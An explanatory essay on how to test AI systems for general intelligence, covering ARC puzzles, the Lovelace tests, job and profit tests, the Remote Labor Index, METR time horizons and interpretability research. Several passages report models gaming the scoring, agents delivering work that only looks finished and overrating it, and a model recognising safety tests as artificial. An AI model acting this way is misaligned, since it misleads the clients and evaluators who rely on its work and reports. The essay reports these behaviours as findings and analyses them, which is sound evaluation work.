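A rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend can still be intelligent, since a different kind of mind might see patterns that people overlook. For general ability, the rule has to keep working, and a tester can check this by giving more than one or two test grids per puzzle. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,600 new puzzles and ten test grids for each. The best model tested got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

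If a model with that score always got either all ten grids in a puzzle right or none, it would get all ten right on 63 per cent of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63 per cent chance on each grid, it would do so on about 1 per cent. The results fall between the two, so the models seem to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly reliable one for many others. Occasional errors in applying a correct rule could explain some of the shortfall from 63 per cent, because a solver that makes such an error on one grid in twenty will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so their results don't show how Astra would do.

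### Practice makes a puzzle less new

Keeping ARC's test puzzles private stops a system from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, some of them very close to the private ones. The model may then have little left to work out on a test puzzle, even if it has never seen that puzzle before.

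The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzle as plain numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. It must have learned the code from ARC material. This shows that the format was familiar, but not that the model had practised on millions of puzzles, since the public ones also use the code. In preliminary experiments, Beger and colleagues also found signs that models were too closely fitted to the usual number code on both versions of ARC-AGI.

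In Chollet's terms, practice raises priors and lowers generalisation difficulty, so the same score becomes weaker, though not worthless, evidence of intelligence. Unlike the lookup machine, a model that solves a new ARC puzzle after practising on a million others has learned something that works beyond its training examples. But the result gives little reason to expect success on a different kind of task.

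ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make practice less useful by releasing few public games and making the hidden ones different. They also compared pairs of games, which were probably too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. These measures protect against copying the public games, but less so against a developer who hires designers to make thousands of similar games. The paper names training on such lookalikes as a danger. An outsider can't tell from Astra's score how much of this practice it had.

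Changing the form of the test each time is the most reliable defence against recall, but it makes scores hard to compare. The first models to try a new version give the best evidence about unfamiliar problems. Their low scores on ARC-AGI-3 may partly reflect the harness rather than a lack of ability, and later high scores may partly reflect practice. To avoid both problems, a tester would need a new kind of task for each generation of models and a harness whose memory features everyone had agreed on in advance.

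### Novelty by date

Another way to make sure a problem is new is to choose a past discovery and train a system only on what was written before it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system able to do this would have general intelligence. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces the proposal to an interview at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on 17 February 2026. In another interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he asked more loosely whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

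The test would be very hard to pass by imitation, because nobody had written the answer down. It would also be fairly easy to mark. In 1911, Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight, but by only about half the correct amount. A system that had found general relativity, rather than repeating his 1911 paper, would give the correct figure. Such a system should also be able to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades.

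Keeping later knowledge out would be difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1950, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. Developers would also have to train the system to follow instructions without using examples that reflect modern physics. The question itself could reveal the answer. Asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time reveals Einstein's central idea, while asking for something interesting about gravity might produce anything.

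Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a family of models called Ranke-4B, each only on text from before a cutoff date, the earliest being 1913. They built the models to help historians explore how people of the time wrote and thought, not to make discoveries. With about four billion parameters, the models are very small by current standards. They show that date-limited training is possible, but provide little evidence about whether a large model could pass Hassabis's test.

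A failure would be hard to interpret. Modern models learn from trillions of words, and far less text survives from before 1911, so a system might fail for lack of training data. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed, despite having general intelligence. A fairer version would use many smaller discoveries made after the cut-off, including some by ordinary researchers, and would give marks for partial progress. Testers can also avoid leaked answers by setting unsolved problems, but then someone has to check the solutions without an answer key.

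## Are creative work, paid work and discovery harder to fake?

A story written to order, a floor plan or a new proof is usually harder to fake than an answer to a test question, because there is no stored answer to copy. Such work is also harder to mark. A judge may overlook a fault, the system may have exploited a weakness in the scoring, or a person may have supplied the important idea. Even a real success shows only that the system can do that kind of work.

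### The Lovelace test

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned her remark into a test. They complained that Turing's test encourages programmers to build tricksters. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

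1. It produces something, such as a story or a piece of music.
2. The result comes from processes the machine can repeat, and not from a hardware fault.
3. The machine's designers, or anyone with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the result.

One objection is that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build it could, with enough time, work out how it produced its result. If the machine learned from data, they could work out what data would have led to that result.

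Developers of neural networks, including language models, write a training procedure and then find out what the network can do by trying it. Selmer Bringsjord's remark to Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect" from their systems was therefore a fair description of most hand-written programs, but not of neural networks. Developers can explain in general how a language model writes a detective story, by predicting one token after another, but they usually can't explain why it made a particular choice, such as giving the detective a limp.

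The result of the test therefore depends on what counts as an explanation. If the general account is enough, every language model fails, however good its stories are, but if the designers have to trace each choice, almost every neural network passes, even a small one that generates inedible recipes. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) points out that surprising results are not the same as creativity.

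A machine that passes the Lovelace test could also fail it later without changing, if researchers learned how to trace its choices and its designers could then explain its work. Block, too, thought that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, but he was concerned with what happens inside the system, while the Lovelace test depends on what the system's designers know.

The encyclopedia article *The Turing Test* questions whether originality needs a separate test. People show originality in almost every conversation by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and Turing's test already covers that. Language models routinely meet this standard, so it would not help a tester tell general systems from narrow ones.

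### Stories to order

*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) drops the condition about the designers. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of requirements, such as a story in which a boy falls in love, aliens abduct him, and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The evaluator then decides whether the result meets the requirements. It doesn't have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could produce. A referee who knows the type of work can veto any request that would be unrealistic for an average person.

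Each request has one more requirement than the last, until the machine fails. Its score is the number of the first request it fails, averaged across evaluators. A machine that first fails on one evaluator's fourth request, another's sixth and a third's eighth scores 6. Riedl describes the score as the average number of challenges passed, which would be 5 here. There is no pass mark, so the score can rank machines but can't show that one is intelligent.

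Riedl called the test "Google-proof". An evaluator could choose five plot elements from a list of 1,000 in more than eight trillion ways, so a stock of ready-made stories would be of little use. The requirements exclude a lookup machine in much the same way as random sums do, but they don't exclude a system that is good only at combining plot elements.

Riedl argued that writing fiction takes common sense, planning and a grasp of what other people think and feel, and he reported that no story generator of the time could pass his test. A current chatbot can write the story about the talking cat in seconds. It may have all those abilities, or an amateur story may need less of them than Riedl assumed. The Winograd Schema Challenge was based on a similar assumption about pronouns, which turned out to be wrong.

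Lovelace 2.0 also relies on a human judge. A survey of creativity tests, *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), lists the "massive human intervention" it requires as a drawback. Over-attribution is less of a risk than in open conversation when the evaluator asks for something anyone can check, such as a talking cat in a story. The risk is higher when the evaluator asks for a moving ending, because the result depends on the evaluator's own reaction.

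The judge has even more influence in experiments that test whether people can tell machine art from human art. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) showed 46 Polish master's students five pairs of pictures, each with one by a person and one by OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and asked them which one the machine had made. The students also judged three pictures one at a time. Under some conditions they did no better than chance, and they liked the machine's pictures as much as the human ones. Gajewska concluded that AI systems can meet the criteria of creative intelligence.

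The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The students set no requirements, so this was closer to Turing's test than to Riedl's. Gajewska also used pictures that OpenAI had already posted on social media, and a company presumably posts its better ones. Selection made a difference in an earlier experiment with poems by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Readers couldn't reliably recognise the machine's poems when a person had picked the best ones, but they could when the poems were chosen at random. Even without human selection, DALL-E 2 could only make pictures, so its success wouldn't have shown general intelligence.

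Judges can also be biased against machines. Gajewska cites research in which people rated paintings as less beautiful and meaningful when told that a machine had made them. Hiding the artist's identity removes that bias, but it doesn't reveal who chose the picture.

### From jobs to profits

Paying customers have less reason than gallery visitors to be impressed by mere novelty. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test". To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress is the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The examples in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls this test even more demanding than one that requires a robot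 to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

The share of jobs that machines can do could rise without any machine becoming general, if engineers built a separate program for each job. Nilsson knew this, and argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job. A tester who uses his measure must therefore require the same system to do all the jobs. The job of roofer's helper raises the same problem as Harnad's Total Turing Test, because a system with no body would fail however intelligent it was.

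Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested giving an AI system $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million (*My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), the system would have to think of a product, plan an online business, find manufacturers and put the product on sale. According to Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*, Suleyman wanted to know whether the system could have a meaningful effect on the world, not whether it was "intelligent as such".

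Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) points out that most people would fail a profit test, and that a simple spreadsheet script for choosing investment funds might pass given enough time. At an annual return of 7 per cent, the script would need about 34 years.

A deadline would rule out the script, but a system could still pass by gambling and getting lucky. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake succeeds one time in ten, so if a developer let ten copies of a system each place one, the chance that at least one would make its million is about 65 per cent. The steps Fortune describes exclude a casino, but launching a product is also a gamble. The result means little unless the developer reports every attempt.

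### A job that nobody has announced

In January 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a test that would be harder to prepare for. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it the Turing-AGI test, AGI being short for artificial general intelligence. It works as follows:

1. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance.
2. The candidate, which may be an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
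3. The candidate may have to train first, for example as a call-centre operator. It then does the job and receives feedback along the way.
4. An AI system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

Ng argues that when developers know what is in a test, they end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. Keeping the job secret prevents this. The training period also helps because it shows whether the system can learn during the test, which Chollet considered the essence of intelligence.

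Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must do, which is the main weakness of his test. A system that can do 60 per cent of remote jobs has a 60 per cent chance of passing if the judge picks one job at random, but only about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing if the judge picks ten. A system that can do 95 per cent of them would pass all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Ten jobs would separate these two systems far better than one, but the test would take weeks and need ten different professionals for comparison.

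Ng also leaves the judge to decide what "as well as" means. A call centre can count the complaints an operator resolves, but a marketing plan has no similar measure. A judge who knows which candidate is the machine may be too generous or too harsh.

If every system failed, Ng would welcome that because it would deflate exaggerated claims about AI. But failure at one job would be weak evidence against general intelligence, since an experienced accountant given two days' training as an architect would probably fail too.

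### The Remote Labor Index

Nobody has yet published a full run of Ng's test. The closest large-scale test so far is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), though it tests separate projects rather than whole jobs. Its 240 projects include architecture, video, product design and data analysis, and most are work that freelancers had already done for clients. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

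An AI agent (a model that can use software to carry out a task) gets the client's instructions and any files the freelancer had. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination.

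Evaluators first used a detailed checklist for each project, but work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They now give an overall verdict and explain it in writing. They agree with each other more than 94 per cent of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5 per cent of it at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. The actual evaluators also know which version is the professional's, so prejudice against machines could lead them to reject some acceptable machine work.

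When Mazeika and colleagues published the test in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer rates of 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, for Anthropic's models, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the best rate in July as 16.1 per cent. That earlier figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its rate would still have been 14.6 per cent.

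Better models may not account for the whole rise, because the newer agents also had a better harness. It gave them up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend $150 on a project and the other two $50 each, although the larger budget was meant to offset Fable 5's higher prices.

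The projects leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests for the research organisation Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

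Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 per cent. This isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 15.8 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, because the two figures measure different things. Epoch's is the share of a marking scheme that the models satisfied, so a report with good charts and a mistaken conclusion could earn most of the marks even though an employer might have to redo it.

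### Work that only looks finished

One freelance project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted it and discovered the problem when someone tried to use the model.

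Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the AI judge | AI judge's passes that people rejected |
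|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | At least 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | At least 56% |

The last column follows from arithmetic. Even if the AI judge passed every project that people passed, people must have rejected the other projects it passed. The judge's agreement with people on the earlier models was no evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the judge to agree with them.

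The AI judge still ranked the models nearly correctly. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge overrated the new ones because it is bad at operating professional software, which it would need to find faults like those in the bathroom model. If so, such a judge will give more false positives to agents that improve the appearance of their work faster than its substance.

Agents also tend to overrate their own work, so the Center for AI Safety gave each one a critic. GPT-5.5 still delivered the misleading picture of the bathroom, so an agent's report that it has finished a project is weak evidence that it has.

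### Time horizons and cheating

The research organisation METR expresses ability as a length of time. It gives tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *b* is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

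Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. The horizon is lowest if a tester counts cheating runs as failures, higher if the tester leaves them out, and highest if the tester counts them as successes.

Counting cheating runs as successes can change the horizon a great deal, because the curve can be quite flat for long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 0.6. A model that succeeds on 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 11 hours. If the tester counts cheating runs as successes and the success rate rises to 70 per cent, the horizon rises to about 66 hours.

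A tester worried about false positives should count a cheating run as a failure, because the system didn't do the work. Finding a weakness in the scoring may take skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. The lowest figure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible. The best solution is to fix the scoring and run the task again. Until then, the tester should report the horizon under all three ways of scoring.

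A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer, so the time-horizon curve fitted the results badly. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A model with a horizon of 11 hours in software may therefore be unable to do a ten-minute job in another field.

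### Discovery

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that no one has solved. A tester should still fix the list of problems and the budget in advance, and report failures as well as successes.

If a model solves 2 problems from a list of 50 on a fixed budget, that is much more informative than a company's announcement of two solved problems. The company could have tried hundreds and mentioned only the ones that worked, or kept spending until something succeeded. The 48 failures, however, would be almost no evidence against the model's general intelligence, because most mathematicians would fail all 50.

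A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found solutions already in the published literature. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it isn't a discovery. Testers therefore have to look for earlier solutions both before the test and after a success.

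Mathematicians can check a proof step by step no matter who wrote it. In laboratory science, it may be harder to find out who contributed what, especially if scientists gave the model their unpublished findings.

If those findings already contained the main idea, even an important result is weak evidence that the model can make discoveries. Clever Hans's questioners also gave him the answers, although they didn't know it.

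A complete record of what people told the model would help show who deserves the credit. A stronger test would be to give a fresh copy of the model only what was publicly known before the project began and see how far it gets. If the copy finds nothing, the scientists' contribution probably mattered. If it reaches the same result several times, the model deserves more of the credit, provided its training data didn't include the scientists' findings.

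### From one field to many

Chen and colleagues put revolutionary discoveries in the highest of their three tiers of evidence for human-level intelligence. Discoveries are the most difficult of the three, but a system can achieve something difficult without having broad abilities. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, including many that nobody had determined and that it therefore could not have copied. Two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it in 2024, but AlphaFold can't write a letter or plan a journey.

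A discovery by a general-purpose language model is better evidence of generality, because the same model can also write letters and plan journeys, but most of that evidence comes from the other tasks. The discovery shows how capable the model is in one field, and it may be that capable because its developers trained it much more in that field than in others. Mathematics and coding suit this kind of training because a program can check many of the answers and reward the model for the right ones.

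Paid work can provide broader evidence from easier tasks. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 categories of work, and none of its projects is as hard as an open problem in mathematics. Fable 5's 38 successes would be better evidence of general intelligence than solving one such problem if they came from most of those categories, but they would only be evidence of a few useful skills if nearly all of them came from two or three.

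## Can looking inside a model settle what its answers cannot?

Levesque's two men give the same total for any sum, but one copies it from an impossibly large book and the other works it out from a pamphlet. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell which man was which, but could find out by opening the books. Researchers can similarly look inside a language model, and for some simple tasks they have shown whether it recalls its answers or calculates them. This affects how far to trust its answers to new questions. Researchers can't yet recognise general intelligence this way, because nobody knows what to look for.

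### Reading a model's activity and changing it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record all of them, change some and run the model again, which they can't do with a brain. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers do.

*Probing* means reading information from a model's activations. To find out whether the activations contain the information that a sentence is about a politician, a researcher runs many labelled sentences through the model and records the activations. The researcher then trains a small separate program, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations, and tests it on new sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score, *w · x + b*, and predicts "politician" if the score is positive. Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list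 of learned weights, and *b* is a constant.

A successful probe shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank, but pushing the needle to "empty" won't stop the engine, because the engine doesn't depend on the gauge.

*Intervention* means changing the activations and watching the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and some of its activations seemed to stand for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*. This result is convincing because "Sacramento" should follow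 if the model first works out the state and then its capital. A nonsensical answer would have proved little, because damage almost anywhere might cause one.

### A board the model never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on Othello-GPT, a small language model they trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs it traps. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3", from 20 million games of random legal play, with no board or rules.

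In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. The researchers then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so it couldn't have been repeating games it had memorised.

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' lowest error rate in any layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

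| Network | Linear probe | More flexible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random settings | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The first row shows why a probe needs a control. A probe did much better than guessing even on a network that had learned nothing, because enough trace of the moves survived in it. The 1.7 per cent error in the last row, about one wrong square per board, is impressive because it is so far below 25.4 per cent.

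The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. In 2,000 tests, half of them using positions that no legal game could reach, the predictions averaged about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.6 when the researchers left the activations alone. The model was therefore using the information that the probe had found.

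Li and colleagues' linear probes did badly because they looked for "black" and "white" pieces. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, and linear probes then read the board almost perfectly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, since the model may store it in a form nobody has thought of.

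*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that Othello-GPT uses rules of thumb about particular squares and stages of the game as well as its internal representation of the board. It seems to rely on that representation less in the last few moves.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Beckmann and Queloz describe three mechanisms that work at the same time. One gives a total of about 92, another indicates that the total ends in 5, and a third indicates that it ends in 95. The model combines these signals and answers 95.

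When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The model could have learned this explanation from human text, regardless of how it did the sum. A model's account of how it reached an answer is therefore weak evidence of the method it used.

A reasoning model writes steps before its answer and reads them as it continues, so they can influence the result. A tester can check whether they do by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

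The model really does add, even though it explains its method wrongly. Finding the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers is much like using the ten-by-ten grid in Levesque's pamphlet, where a few stored facts are enough for an enormous number of sums. Other models also seem to have a general method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating this helix like the hand of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B.

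### Good predictions without Newton's law

A model can also predict extremely well without having learned the law behind its data. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from geometrical patterns. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had learned to predict planetary positions, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's law.

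Researchers trained a model on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, written as lists of positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

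A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the forces the model predicted for 10,000 more solar systems. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

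That comparison was partly unfair. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so the model could not infer a planet's mass from its path, yet it needed that mass to predict the force. But this can't explain the failure in our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass made no difference. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a nonsensical formula.

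Vafa and colleagues gave the network a few examples of a new task and examined its answers for the remaining cases, without inspecting its activations. Any learner with so little information has to rely on tendencies it already has. The researchers tested Othello models this way by labelling each board position 0 or 1 at random and training the models on 100 examples at a time. A model that relied on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers for lists that lead to different positions.

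A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on 20 million games did no better on either measure than an untrained one. Four other types of network improved on the first measure and got worse on the second. The researchers also trained a model to draw the board. When it drew the board wrongly, the drawing often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A model can keep a record of the board that is good enough for choosing legal moves, and rely on it to choose them, without using it for a new task. General intelligence also requires using such records for new tasks, and interventions on the original task can't show whether a model can do that.

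The orbit study is good evidence that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, which were trained on physics textbooks and can apply Newton's formula when asked. It also doesn't show that neural networks can't find the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite a network that recovered it after researchers built Newton's laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the cause of the failure as an open question.

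### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these make it hard to maintain that language models only match surface patterns. By understanding they mean seeing how things are connected, which asks for less than Searle did. They distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.
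- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate cases with one rule.

Their main example of a principle comes from a very small model that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. On that clock, 55 plus 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The model first memorised the sums in its training data and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly 100 per cent of the sums it had never seen right.

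The researchers found that the model had learned to turn each number *a* into the angle 2πka/113 and to combine two angles *x* and *y* with standard formulas such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Because angles repeat after a full turn, sums of 113 or more wrapped around automatically. The model did this for five values of *k* at once. A single value also gives high scores to some wrong answers, but only the right answer scores highly on all five.

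The researchers switched off different parts of the network during training and found that the method had formed before the score on new sums peaked. Memorised answers had been interfering with it. An ordinary test at that point would have given a false negative, which internal evidence could have corrected.

Beckmann and Queloz claim only that language models *can* have such mechanisms, not that a typical answer comes from them. They call a model a "motley mix" of memorised text, shortcuts and real methods, all working at once. In one study, a model had a mechanism for judging whether an argument was logically valid, but it was less likely to accept valid arguments with absurd premises because other mechanisms responded to the content. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even wide success doesn't show whether a model relies on a few general principles or many shallow tricks.

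They also think this mix makes a model less trustworthy than a mind that looks for simple principles. For a capability test, an untidy method isn't a fault in itself, but it gives less reason to expect success on the next task, because any of the tricks may fail there.

### Unspoken words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a way to find concepts that a model is using but hasn't written down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. In simplified form:

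word scores = W × J × h

Here *h* is the list of activations in one layer, *J* is the effect that a small change in *h* has on the final layer, averaged over a thousand passages, and *W* is the model's own conversion from the final layer to words. The averaging shows what the activations generally dispose the model to say, whatever it is writing at the time.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. When the researchers suppressed this kind of activity, the model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing anything down.

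Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace", which a theory in neuroscience describes as a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use at once. They claim the model's version has several of the same functions, such as supporting reports and deliberate reasoning. They don't claim the model has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. They also describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. For example, its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

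Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache explain that the research was still changing while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

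A shared store of this kind would help a generally intelligent system, because many tasks could use the same information. But finding one doesn't show how many tasks the system can do. The lens may be more useful for exposing bad tests. In some safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as artificial. A tester might also use it to look for signs that a model has recognised a supposedly new puzzle, though this wouldn't catch every case.

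### What the tools can invent or miss

Researchers may read more structure into a network than it has. Even the untrained Othello network's activations produced a jumbled version of the board's grid. Sparse autoencoders, the tool behind the Golden Gate Bridge finding, pose a similar risk. These separate networks rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active "features", which people then examine and name. Beckmann and Queloz note that some of these features fail on new data and that others may be statistical accidents.

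Readers can also read too much into the words used to label a model's activations. The Jacobian lens sometimes produces words such as "panic" and "damn", which readers can easily take as signs of feelings. Strictly, such a word shows only that the activations make the model more likely to say it.

The tools also miss a great deal. Tracing one sum through a model reveals little about how it handles a word problem or a legal question, and several mechanisms may contribute to the same answer. Outsiders can't inspect a model unless its developer releases it or gives them access. The findings about Claude come mostly from Anthropic's own staff, although others can try the Jacobian lens on open models.

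No one has identified an internal mark of general intelligence. Researchers knew what to look for in models trained on Othello because they could write down the correct board, and in models trained on orbits because they already had Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a candidate structure to test for, and no one can supply one for an unsolved problem or for ability in general.

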